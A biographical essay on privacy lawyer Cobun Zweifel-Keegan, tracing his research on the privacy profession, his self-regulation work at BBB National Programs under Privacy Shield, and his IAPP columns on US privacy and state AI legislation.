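# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan: privacy lawyer and IAPP managing director in Washington

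## Legal training and early research on the privacy profession

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan is a US data privacy lawyer who has run the Washington, D.C. office of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) since February 2022. Much of his job is explaining US policy on privacy, and more recently on artificial intelligence, to the people who have to carry it out inside organisations. He does this at conferences and in a regular column, "A view from DC", and he also takes those people's views to congressional leaders, federal officials and civil society groups. Soon after law school, he began studying the idea that trained professionals carry privacy norms into the organisations that employ them, and his later work has been based on it. Scholars disagree about how far these professionals succeed.

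The IAPP is a non-profit membership body founded in 2000. When it announced Zweifel-Keegan's appointment, the IAPP (2022) described its work as helping to "define, promote and improve the privacy profession globally". It runs training courses, exams and conferences, and offers local chapter meetings, a job board and an online library of templates, forms and checklists.

A privacy professional works to make an organisation's handling of personal data lawful and responsible. This can include writing internal rules, answering people who ask what a company holds about them, dealing with data breaches, and reviewing new products before they launch. The review often takes the form of a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of what a project will do with personal data and what could go wrong. Privacy professionals include lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. *The State of the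 Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study of these professionals, covers those who oversee, audit or advise on assessments as well as those who conduct them.

The United States had fewer than 150 privacy professionals at the end of the 1990s, according to IAPP president J. Trevor Hughes in iTnews' *The path of privacy*. In Business NH Magazine's *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*, Hughes now expects the world to need between 1.5 and 2.5 million within five to ten years. Both figures come from the head of an organization that trains privacy professionals, so the forecast in particular is best read as partly a hope.

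Zweifel-Keegan holds two IAPP certificates, and their initials usually follow his name. The CIPP/US (Certified Information Privacy Professional) covers US privacy law, and there are versions for other jurisdictions, including China. The CIPM (Certified Information Privacy Manager) covers running a privacy programme. Each certificate shows that the holder has passed an exam, but it is not a licence to practise, as admission to the bar is, or evidence of how the holder behaves at work. Hughes told Mainebiz, a business newspaper in Maine, that the IAPP wanted a credential to show mastery of "a common body of knowledge", because a few years earlier almost anyone could claim to be a privacy professional and nobody could really argue. In *The State of Privacy in 2017* (2017), the IAPP's certification director wrote that the demand for certificates came from the professionals themselves, who wanted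 "more validation of the profession".

### Education and the Westin fellowship

Zweifel-Keegan earned an undergraduate degree in psychology at Colorado College and graduated in 2016 from the University of Colorado School of Law, where he was executive editor of the *Colorado Technology Law Journal*. As a student he interned at the law firm Hogan Lovells; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that is also the main federal privacy regulator; the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group; and the telecommunications company AT&T. According to his IAPP biography, *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*, he wanted a broad range of perspectives on privacy and communications law. These organizations included a regulator and a large company that held customer data, but no consumer or civil liberties group.

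He shares his first name with a creek in West Virginia, and says he became fascinated with privacy when he realised that his unusual name made him easy to trace online. His psychology degree had a more lasting effect on his work. The IAPP credits it with his interest in "the design of mechanisms that spread privacy norms". This is a social scientist's approach, which involves looking at who teaches a norm, who copies it from whom, and why a company would follow it where no statute applies. A lawyer would more naturally ask what the rule is and whether a company has broken it.

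He began working on this straight away, as a research fellow at the IAPP's Westin Research Center from 2016 to 2017. The IAPP created the center in 2013 to produce "practical, applicable research" and to bring future leaders into the field. It is named after Alan Westin, one of the founding scholars of privacy. Zweifel-Keegan studied the privacy profession itself, looking at the global spread of uniform data privacy norms and the part that the arrival of privacy professionals played in it.

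If a privacy officer in Denver and another in Dublin have studied from overlapping syllabuses, downloaded the same template for an impact assessment and met at the same conference, they will probably run their programmes in similar ways, even though different laws bind their employers. When one of them changes jobs, the habits move too. But a multinational company that must obey a strict law in one market may also find it cheaper to follow that law everywhere, and its privacy staff in other countries would then be applying a foreign statute. Both explanations predict similar practices across borders, so the similarity alone cannot show which is right.

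### "Enter the professionals"

The fellowship led to a book chapter, "Enter the professionals: organizational privacy in the digital age", which he wrote with Hughes for *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*. Cambridge University Press published it in April 2018 as chapter 22, in the part titled "New Approaches to Improve the Status Quo". In their introduction, *Consumer Privacy and the Future of Society*, the handbook's editors, Polonetsky, Tene and Selinger, cite the chapter (under the name "Cobun Keegan") to support their statement that privacy had within a decade "matured into a full-fledged profession". They identify such a profession by its body of knowledge, professional certifications and formal legal status.

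The last of these was topical because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect a month after the book came out. The regulation required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, a job that companies had created for their own reasons, and set out the officer's duties and protections.

Still, the editors' statement concerns whether a profession exists, not whether companies treat people's data any better for employing its members. People inside the IAPP had tended to think they do. In an annual governance report produced with the accounting firm EY, the IAPP (2015) observed that privacy programmes do not just happen, and that privacy professionals create and govern them. That is surely right, but a programme is a set of procedures, and a company can have plenty of procedures and still have a product that collects far too much data.

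The IAPP also had an interest in the research. It paid for the fellowship's setting, its president co-wrote the chapter, and it gains members whenever companies decide they need privacy staff. Hughes has been open about this, telling Business NH Magazine that a national privacy law would bring the association significant growth. This does not make the thesis false, but it is a good reason to look at what researchers outside the IAPP found.

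### Do privacy professionals change what companies do?

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, scholars of law and information, provide the best evidence that they do. They set out to explain a change since 1994, when the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven US companies. He found that few gave privacy any attention and that some ignored the policies they had. Smith blamed vague law and wanted stronger, European-style regulation, which the United States never adopted. Yet by the time Bamberger and Mulligan did their research, companies in every sector had hired chief privacy officers, many of them senior executives, and privacy audits had become routine.

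To find out why, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders of the field. They published the first results in 2011 as *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, and a book, *Privacy on the Ground*, in 2015, after adding interviews in several European countries. The officers treated the law as a minimum. They talked about keeping customers' trust and meeting changing expectations, and several called themselves stewards of other people's data. They thought little of notice and consent, in which a company publishes a policy and treats a customer's continued use as agreement. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that privacy professionals, together with the FTC, privacy advocates, and pressure from the market and the press, had made American privacy protection more substantial than critics who read only the statutes had recognized.

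This supports the view Zweifel-Keegan was researching a few years later, but with two limits. First, the interviewees were the officers whom other officers most admired, and they were describing their own work. Their accounts can show what good practice looks like from the top of a company, but not how common it is or whether it affects the product. Second, the officers themselves gave much of the credit to the FTC, to state laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and to the press. Some owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers. If they are right, the profession may be how outside pressure influences a company, and it might do much less without that pressure.

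For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Ezra Waldman, then a professor at New York Law School, interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, along with 14 lawyers at private firms who handled privacy work. The article draws on about forty of these interviews. Waldman found roughly a third of the interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others, and some of the rest by approaching strangers at technology conferences. All but one asked for some degree of anonymity.

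The technologists' idea of privacy was much narrower than the chief privacy officers'. Many took it to mean encryption or giving users notice, and many thought users' privacy was outside their job. Few could remember ever meeting with a lawyer or privacy professional about what they were building. Waldman attributes this partly to how companies are organized. Where privacy staff form a separate department and engineers design alone, the staff have no chance to raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. The product then reflects the engineers' understanding of privacy, because they build it. Waldman gives the example of the first release of the game Pokémon Go, which took full access to the Google account of any player who signed in with one. The developers called this an error.

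The two studies conflict less than they appear to. They sampled different people, and Waldman says the interviews cannot represent all technologists or all lawyers. He says they raise the question of whether the chief privacy officers' vision has been "fully realized". His study also left out in-house lawyers, who are among the people most likely to convey that vision to engineers. The IAPP gave Waldman's paper its best paper award at the 2017 Privacy Law Scholars Conference.

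A harsher criticism is that compliance work can become symbolic. A company appoints an officer, adopts a policy and completes its assessments, and regulators and customers take these as proof that it protects privacy, even though it collects data as before. On this view, the professionals' work protects the practices it was meant to restrain. Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, starts from the observation that technology companies have hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and data protection officers. The book then describes how, in the words of an endorsement at the front, these professionals "gradually accommodate themselves to surveillance capitalism", an economy that runs on the commercial use of personal data.

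The IAPP has itself published a similar concern, which is one reason to take this one seriously. In its *Should the privacy profession adopt a code of ethics*, Pols, an interviewee, doubts that such a code could work because so many people in the field are lawyers, who owe loyalty to their clients. The client is the company, so even a conscientious lawyer doesn't owe that loyalty to the people whose data the company holds. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, adds that a new code could conflict with the one lawyers already have. The chief privacy officers who spoke of stewardship were describing an attitude, which offers weak protection when it conflicts with a duty to the employer.

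More recent figures are somewhat more favourable to the profession. In *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026), a survey of software developers, 65% agreed that staff meetings in their organisation frequently discussed privacy issues, and 67% agreed that employees had enough technical solutions to deal with them. The other statements about the workplace drew more agreement. In the same survey, 74% said they occasionally or often restricted access to personal data so that only the end user could see it. If these answers are accurate, privacy is a more ordinary part of engineering work than it was for the people Waldman met. But the developers were reporting on themselves, the questions differed from Waldman's, and the results don't show whether privacy professionals played any part. Samarin and colleagues (2025) note that little is still known empirically about who puts privacy into practice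 inside organisations, or how they do it effectively. A study that followed the same products before and after a company hired privacy staff would help much more than further interviews.

The friendly and the critical research agree that outside enforcement helps. Bamberger and Mulligan's officers said that FTC enforcement had strengthened their position, and Waldman found that companies that had been through strong regulatory intervention were better at getting privacy into design. That suggests a more modest version of the thesis, in which professionals change corporate conduct mainly where somebody outside the company can hold it to account. Zweifel-Keegan's stated interests have come to include both professionals and outside accountability. *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, the Colorado technology policy centre where he is a fellow, describes his focus as the role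 of professionals "and independent accountability mechanisms" in spreading good practice. These mechanisms are outside bodies that check whether a company keeps its promises, and he advised such bodies between his fellowship and his return to the IAPP.

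## Privacy programs at BBB National Programs and the case for supervised self-regulation

Zweifel-Keegan joined the Better Business Bureau (BBB) in 2017, after his fellowship, and worked there and at its successor until he returned to the IAPP in early 2022. Americans mostly know the BBB as a place to complain about local businesses, but its national council also ran self-regulation programmes, in which companies voluntarily accept rules and let an outside body check on them. Some of the programmes were more than fifty years old, according to Fox Business' *Businesses look to self-regulate the use of AI in hiring*. In 2019 the council split into two non-profits, one for the local bureaus and one for the industry programmes, called BBB National Programs. Zweifel-Keegan moved to BBB National Programs and by 2020 was deputy director of privacy initiatives. He also advised BBB EU Privacy Shield,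 a service that handled Europeans' complaints about US companies.

### How Privacy Shield worked

EU law restricts the export of personal data because a company could otherwise escape European privacy rules by moving its customers' records abroad. The United States has no general federal privacy law. EU and US officials therefore agreed on Privacy Shield, which covered only American companies that promised more privacy protection than US law required.

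The EU-US Privacy Shield opened in 2016. To join, a company first brought its practices and published privacy policy into line with a set of principles, which included letting Europeans see the data it held about them. It also chose an independent body to hear any complaints it could not settle itself. The company then certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed the principles, and the department added its name to a public list. The company had to renew its certification every year, but no inspection visit was required.

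The promise was enforceable because it was public. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including those that falsely claim to follow the principles. Bryant Fry, then a deputy director at BBB National Programs, explained in DataGrail's *Interview Series* (2019) that companies chose whether to sign up, but the FTC could enforce their commitments once they had. By July 2019 the Commerce Department had approved almost 5,000 certifications, and more than 1,100 of the companies used the BBB's complaint service.

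In an article for the IAPP, *How independent dispute resolution fosters the exercise of data subject rights*, Zweifel-Keegan described how the BBB handled complaints about those companies. Suppose a customer in Lyon asked one of them, an American clothing shop, for a copy of her data and heard nothing back. Having contacted the shop first, as the rules required, she could complain to the BBB for free. If her complaint was eligible, the staff would try "conciliation", which meant helping her frame the request, reminding the shop of its obligations and looking for a solution both could accept. If that failed, she could ask an independent arbitrator to decide, though people rarely did.

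The shop had agreed by contract to accept the result, and the BBB could refer the shop to the FTC if it did not comply. The customer had made no such agreement and could still take her claim to the French data protection authority, which would work with the Commerce Department, and then to last-resort arbitration under Privacy Shield.

The BBB service received 867 complaints in the reporting year before he wrote, fewer than one for each participating company, and many were ineligible. Only one other complaint body reported any eligible cases that year. The low numbers could mean that the companies behaved well or that few Europeans knew the service existed.

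He also advised on the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which began among Asia-Pacific economies. An approved outside body, called an accountability agent, checks a company's policies and practices against common requirements before certifying it, and a regulator can enforce the company's commitments afterwards. BBB National Programs (2020) later noted in its news listings that a global version of the system opened in April 2024. Zweifel-Keegan had followed the expansion in his IAPP column.

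### The 2020 interview and the fall of Privacy Shield

In July 2020 the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield. In an IAPP interview a little over a month later, Zweifel-Keegan gave his fullest defence of the kind of programme he worked on. He called himself an advocate for "certain kinds of self-regulation and co-regulation". In co-regulation, government and industry share the work of writing and enforcing the rules. Self-regulation, he said, "can be robust when it includes independent oversight". Privacy Shield offered customers several ways to complain. It also had a public list of participants, which no other legal route for transferring the data provided.

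He also said that businesses do improve their privacy practices "as the bar is raised", "so long as there isn't too ...". In his article, he explained how this happens. A customer complaint can reveal failures in privacy operations that even a well-meaning company may not have noticed, and an outside body then makes sure that the company takes a second look.

This account of how complaints can help is sensible, and it fits Bamberger and Mulligan's finding that outside pressure gave privacy officers more influence. But it is weak evidence that companies in general improve, because Zweifel-Keegan was reporting what he had seen among companies that had volunteered for supervision, which were probably more willing to improve than those that had not.

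He said the judgment did not shock him. His first reaction was "more just sadness for the privacy profession", because the court seemed to be closing off every fully compliant way for US businesses to align with EU standards. That was a little too gloomy, since the court left in place the standard contract clauses that many companies already used for transfers. But it told companies to check whether the receiving country's law undermined the clauses, and US surveillance law made that hard to judge.

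Surveillance was the court's main objection to Privacy Shield as well. US intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data, and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge this in court. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in his article that the judges did not make the same criticism of the procedures for complaining about businesses. He was right, but their silence is weak evidence that they approved of those procedures, since the case was mainly about government access. The BBB could get the customer in Lyon an answer from a clothing shop, but it could not help her with a complaint against the National Security Agency. He told the IAPP that he was "not an expert on the surveillance side", and argued only that EU consumers were better off with a robust framework for commercial transfers than without one.

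### The successor framework

The replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, came into force in 2023 and left the commercial side largely unchanged. Companies still certify themselves, and must still offer individuals a free and independent complaint service, as the American Arbitration Association's *IRM Services for the Data Privacy Framework Program* sets out. For complaints about surveillance, the United States added a Data Protection Review Court within the executive branch.

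The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). The EU's General Court had rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and his appeal was pending. A newer threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause.

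EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements. He wants the Commission to withdraw the decision and is preparing another challenge. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has asked for a review.

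US and Commission officials reply that little has changed. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, told an IAPP conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint had to pass through the company, the independent complaint body and arbitration before it reached the agency. Zweifel-Keegan described much the same sequence in 2020. But opponents question whether the FTC is independent, and its ability to enforce promises does not show that it is. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, defend the separate procedure for surveillance complaints, which they expect to survive.

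This dispute is more awkward for Zweifel-Keegan's argument than the 2020 judgment. The earlier objection concerned intelligence agencies and left his side of the system alone, whereas *Slaughter* affects the regulator that enforces every company's promise. He hosted an online discussion of the ruling on 6 July with Maneesha Mithal, a former head of the FTC's privacy division. White reported in *After Slaughter* that Mithal expected "a lot less predictability" from the agency but saw no retreat from privacy enforcement. If Zweifel-Keegan was right that companies improve only when uncertainty is limited, they have little reason to invest in a third arrangement that is under legal attack.

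### Overseers paid by the companies they oversee

A complaint service that is free to the public is usually funded by the companies it oversees. This gives it a reason to treat them leniently, since a strict overseer may lose customers to a less strict rival. The concern long predates Privacy Shield. Galexia's *Benchmarks for Global Privacy Standards* (2009) recommended "great care" over fees from organisations that might become the subject of a complaint.

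TRUSTe shows how a privacy program can fail. The company sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, including seals for Safe Harbor, the predecessor to Privacy Shield. It told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had failed to make clients stop calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

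TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive expressed regret for not living up to "our own standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Under the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, the company paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and took on extra reporting duties for its children's privacy programme.

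TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells a complaint service that meets the requirements of the Data Privacy Framework. Although the service is supposed to give customers independent redress, TrustArc's *Dispute Resolution Services* promotes it to companies as a way to "minimize risk of escalation to an enforcement agency or media" and promises to keep disputes confidential.

BBB National Programs is a non-profit with no shareholders, but it still had a conflict of interest. Fry said his team helped companies prepare their privacy policies for certification and also processed complaints against those companies. Staff who have helped a company follow the rules may find it awkward to conclude that the company broke them.

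The best reply is that, in the design Zweifel-Keegan described, the paid overseer did not have the final say. A customer who thought the BBB was too lenient could go to her national regulator, and the complaint bodies had to publish annual reports. The FTC could also punish an overseer that lied about its work, as it did with TRUSTe. Companies that used private contract clauses instead did not appear on any public list, so removing Privacy Shield did not replace it with a stricter overseer.

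The reply works well for complaints, because the customer in Lyon knows whether she received her data. It is weaker for certification, because nobody looking at a TRUSTe seal could tell that the annual check had never happened. The FTC's complaint covered about seven years of these lapses. CBPR depends on certification, so much of the objection still applies to it. An overseer that certifies companies needs somebody to inspect its files regularly, and a penalty large enough to deter it from skipping work.

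### Teen privacy and AI in hiring

Zweifel-Keegan also worked on programmes for areas where there was little law. According to his IAPP biography, he "facilitated the development" of new programmes on youth privacy and the use of AI in employment.

The youth programme covered teenagers because the federal children's online privacy law stops at age 13. BBB National Programs studied teenagers' apps in October 2020 and found that 82% carried advertising, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *TeenAge Privacy Program*. The center, which BBB National Programs had founded a month earlier to develop new programmes, brought together businesses from consumer goods, children's marketing, and wireless and media technology. Their roadmap came out in April 2022, shortly after Zweifel-Keegan left. Under the roadmap, companies should tell users aged 13 to 17 what they collect or infer about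 them, and consider more private default settings and limits on who can message them, as Bloomberg Law's *New Teen Data Roadmap Seeks to Fill Gap in Kids’ Privacy Law* (2022) reported.

The work on hiring involved Zweifel-Keegan in AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employers were already using software to sort job applications, and there were fears that it would reject qualified people or discriminate by race, sex or disability. Eric Reicin, the chief executive of BBB National Programs, argued for voluntary rules in *AI Can Be A Force For Good In Recruiting And Hiring New Employees*, posted in December 2021, while Zweifel-Keegan still worked there. Reicin cited a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of employers believed that screening software had filtered out qualified applicants. He suggested regular audits, human oversight and telling applicants about the software, and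 doubted that "top-down government regulation" was the best solution.

The finished principles and certification protocols appeared on 8 June 2023, more than a year after Zweifel-Keegan had left. The announcement by BBB National Programs (2023) credits Reicin and Robert O'Hara, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, with leading the working group, and does not mention Zweifel-Keegan. He seems to have helped start the project, but there is no good reason to credit him with writing the principles. The law firm had described its part in creating them by mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so much of the drafting was probably done before that release.

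Eighteen companies took part, including Amazon, Microsoft and Unilever. An employer that wants certification must tell applicants that it uses AI, understand how its vendor's tool works and keep monitoring the tool for biased results. It is less clear who checks compliance. Fox Business reported that independent third parties perform the certification, but the announcement describes the protocols as a framework for "self-certifying compliance", and O'Hara called them a baseline for developing an independent certification programme. The difference matters because Zweifel-Keegan's case for self-regulation depended on independent oversight. Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers that use such tools in hiring to have an independent auditor test them for bias.

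## The IAPP's Washington office and the arrival of AI governance

On 7 February 2022 the IAPP announced that Zweifel-Keegan would return as its managing director for Washington, D.C. It described the job as dealing with congressional leaders, federal agencies, the White House, industry and civil society, and keeping members "informed of - and engaged in" privacy developments in the capital. The announcement did not mention AI. The IAPP also named Isabelle Roccia, who came from the software trade group BSA, to the matching post in Brussels, where she was to be the association's "public voice" in Europe and advise on expanding there.

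The IAPP calls itself policy neutral, which limits how it can engage with lawmakers. A trade association in Washington normally takes positions on bills and asks lawmakers to vote accordingly. A neutral association can still tell them what complying with a bill would involve and introduce them to the people who would do that work, but it should not campaign for or against the bill. The IAPP has a practical reason for this restraint, because an advertising company's privacy officer and a regulator's staff lawyer can hold the same certificate and want opposite laws.

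### A signed column at a neutral association

Within weeks of his appointment, Zweifel-Keegan was writing a regular roundup called "Heard around DC". The earliest edition on his list of contributions is for 14 March 2022. The name "A view from DC" first appeared on 13 May and replaced the old one over the following weeks. The column goes out in the IAPP's free newsletters and was still running on 4 December 2026, when *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* covered proposals to regulate the speed of AI development. He usually ends by asking readers for feedback, updates and something silly, such as "stochastic parrots" or "kumbaya".

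His recent columns are labeled "Opinion" and carry an editor's note that the IAPP is policy neutral and publishes such pieces so that members hear "a broad spectrum of views". The note would suit an outside contributor better than the association's own Washington director, whose title appears beside his name. A congressional aide who has met him as the IAPP's representative can't easily read his columns as the views of a private individual.

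He deals with this mainly by giving opinions on how to approach a problem and leaving others to judge the bills. In 2026 a consumer group published a model law on chatbots that included limits on using people's conversations for advertising. In *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan neither backed nor opposed the model law. He wrote that "reasonable privacy experts" would disagree on the questions it raised and should start discussing them before industry habits had settled.

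He did make a substantive point about the scope of such laws, which both supporters and opponents of the model law could use. A law that covered only "inputs" and "outputs" might miss material that an app adds to prompts out of the user's sight. A language model retains nothing from one exchange to the next, so an app that seems to remember its user has to store earlier conversations in a database, search it for relevant items and add them to the next prompt.

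His sympathies show more in his tone. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, mocked AI guidance documents and what their supporters "call 'best practices'". Zweifel-Keegan reported this in the IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, then asked readers to send him "feedback, updates and best practices". The joke is mild, but IAPP members are trained in best practices. The association can far more easily be neutral between two privacy bills than between having rules and having none, because rules bring it members.

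### The turn to AI in 2023

The titles listed on his IAPP page show that he moved into AI in early 2023. The 2022 titles concern the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (a bill for a national privacy law), the FTC, and children's data, and none mentions AI. "Should ChatGPT slow down?" came out at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and at least seven more of his column titles named AI that year. In the first months of 2024, nearly every listed title was about privacy again, as Congress considered another national privacy bill.

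The first of these columns, the IAPP's *Should ChatGPT slow down*, responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked for a six-month pause in developing systems such as large language models. Zweifel-Keegan called demands for a slowdown "the latest hot trend in tech circles" and quoted three critics of the letter but nobody who defended it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought the letter's speculative risks distracted from harm already happening. Emily Bender, a linguist, was more worried about concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on.

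Zweifel-Keegan himself argued that generative AI raises two kinds of privacy problem. Developers may train a model on personal data, and the finished service collects more from the people who use it. He thought privacy staff could have "an immediate impact" on the second problem, because somebody has to decide whether to keep users' chat histories apart, whether to train on them, and whether to let plug-ins read a user's contacts. He rightly called these "classic privacy questions". But he didn't answer the question in his title, which was how fast companies should build more capable systems and had little to do with personal data.

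That June, in *Could the Senate act on AI before privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the 2022 privacy bill already contained AI rules. It would have made companies evaluate the design of their algorithms and assess their effects, and the FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced it. Anyone who had followed the bill closely had therefore been following AI legislation too, which gave a privacy lawyer a better reason to take up AI. He also praised the new BBB principles for AI in hiring, without mentioning his own part in the BBB's earlier work on AI.

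As for the question in that title, the Senate passed neither. In September 2023, rival subcommittees scheduled AI hearings for the same hour. Zweifel-Keegan described this in the IAPP's *US Senate is back in session tackling AI* as a sign that senators were competing to lead on AI. A week later, he correctly predicted that Congress would not produce coordinated AI legislation that year.

That prediction closed Zweifel-Keegan's column *The professor and the politicos*, which was mostly about one witness at the hearings, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Hartzog told senators that ethical principles and transparency were only "half-measures" without legal protections behind them. Zweifel-Keegan presented the testimony with evident respect and did not defend self-regulation against it. The criticism applied less to the self-regulation he had supported in 2020, which relied on the FTC to enforce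 companies' promises. Hartzog also warned that regulators who go "straight to putting up guardrails" never ask whether a particular system should exist. That warning is harder for the IAPP's members, because a company that hires someone to govern its AI has usually already decided that the system should exist.

*The fight over defining AI is far from over*, published by the IAPP in November, is the most lawyerly of the 2023 columns. It discusses how a law's definitions determine whom it covers. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that used a definition Congress had passed in 2020. That definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, but it also describes them as using inputs to perceive "real and virtual environments". Zweifel-Keegan asked whether a system that perceived only one kind would fall outside it. A broad definition has the opposite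 problem, since it can include a spreadsheet's sort function.

Lawmakers had responded by defining AI broadly and reserving the heavier duties for high-risk systems, which moved the argument to what counts as high risk. Draft guidance for federal agencies, for example, presumed that emotion-detection software affected people's rights unless an agency's chief AI officer documented a reason to decide otherwise. This analysis is useful whether the reader wants more regulation or less.

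At the same time, the IAPP was expanding into AI governance, meaning the laws, internal procedures and outside checks that direct how organisations build and use AI. In early November 2023 it held a conference in Boston, AI Governance Global, where Zweifel-Keegan moderated a panel on accountability. It had also set up an AI Governance Center and was offering "AI Governance Professional" training. The IAPP's *Implications of the AI executive order for business* (2023), which his page lists among his contributions, recommended this training along with more general steps, such as making somebody accountable for AI and keeping records of its use. It also cautioned that a new administration could change direction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

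His job description grew to include AI governance. His IAPP biography describes him as bringing the voices of "privacy professionals" into technology policy, while the later Silicon Flatirons profile refers to "privacy professionals and AI governance professionals". Some privacy skills carry over well, and Biden's order directed officials to adapt privacy impact assessments to AI. But a privacy officer who knows how to ask whether a company needs a customer's date of birth may have little idea how to test whether a model helps people make weapons.

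### Tracking state AI law

Without a general federal law, the states wrote most of the new rules, and much of Zweifel-Keegan's AI work has been following them. The IAPP credits him as a contributor to its tracker of state AI bills, a chart for organisations that want to know which requirements they may soon face.

The chart in the IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), updated on 3 March, lists eight signed laws in five states and about 55 active proposals. Each row shows how far a bill has got and whether it covers all AI systems, only the most capable general-purpose models, only automated decisions, or only generative AI. Twelve columns set out possible duties under the headings of governance, transparency, assurance and individual rights. These duties include staff training, labels on AI products, outside review and a way to appeal a decision. A number in a column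 shows who has the duty, with 1 for organisations that use a system, 2 for its developers and 3 for distributors. California's SB 53, for instance, has only 2s because its duties fall on developers.

The chart leaves out laws that apply only to government, bills that merely create a task force, and laws for a single sector, such as New York City's rules on hiring software. The IAPP adds that listing a provision conveys no "editorial or policy position". That seems fair, although the columns closely resemble the topics a compliance programme would cover.

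The tracker also treats voluntary measures the same as mandatory ones, as Zweifel-Keegan and Richard Sentinella, then the IAPP's AI governance research fellow, explained in the organisation's review of the 2025 legislative session. Many bills offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they choose to take certain precautions. Under the Texas law passed that year, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid prosecution if its risk programme substantially follows a recognised framework. A number in the chart may therefore refer to an obligation or an incentive, and a compliance officer has to read the bill to find out which.

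The decision to leave out single-sector laws has mattered more as legislators have moved towards narrower bills. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by David Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, listed this shift first. Botero held the Westin fellowship, which was Zweifel-Keegan's first job at the IAPP. The two cited counts by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Legislators had introduced at least 240 more by 1 February 2026, according to another estimate. Few of these bills resembled the EU's AI Act, which applies one set of rules to many industries.

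The second trend was other states following California and New York in regulating frontier models, the most capable of their time. The third was chatbot regulation, with more than 60 bills in 30 states, many of which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human or would protect children who use them. The fourth was a right to appeal automated decisions. At least eight states were considering a procedure that would let a rejected applicant, for example, send in documents and have the decision reviewed by a person who could overturn it. The last trend was regulation of prices that software sets for each customer using personal data. New York already required shops to disclose such pricing, and retailers were challenging the law as a violation of free speech.

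New state laws soon supported the emphasis on chatbots and pricing. Later that spring, Zweifel-Keegan gave a 20-minute briefing with Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, their slide deck, listed new chatbot laws in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and a Maryland law on personalised pricing.

In Colorado, by contrast, a revision would remove the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the risk assessments from the state's 2024 law against discriminatory AI decisions, leaving mostly transparency requirements. The law had been the leading example of a general state AI law, and the parts to be removed would have given AI governance staff the most to do. The slides' advice about Congress was "Don't count on a federal uniform standard".

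### The moratorium and preemption

Congress had by then tried to stop the states altogether. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. This was a strong form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and Zweifel-Keegan marked up the changes for IAPP members, according to the IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

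Two weeks later, Zweifel-Keegan told Grande (2025), in *Top Data Privacy & AI Developments Of 2025*, that the attempt had shown what deregulation might look like for the states, and that the subject "isn't going anywhere". He said the vote meant that "not everyone is on the same page" about how far to limit AI. That wording doesn't fit a 99 to 1 vote well, but he was right that the senators who voted together did not agree.

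He explained why in the IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. Cruz and his House counterpart, Brett Guthrie, wanted light regulation. Blackburn put children's safety first, and turned against the compromise after 130 organisations warned that it protected state laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A third group, including the California representative Jay Obernolte, wanted a pause so that Congress could write its own rules. The column is good political reporting and does not show how he would have voted.

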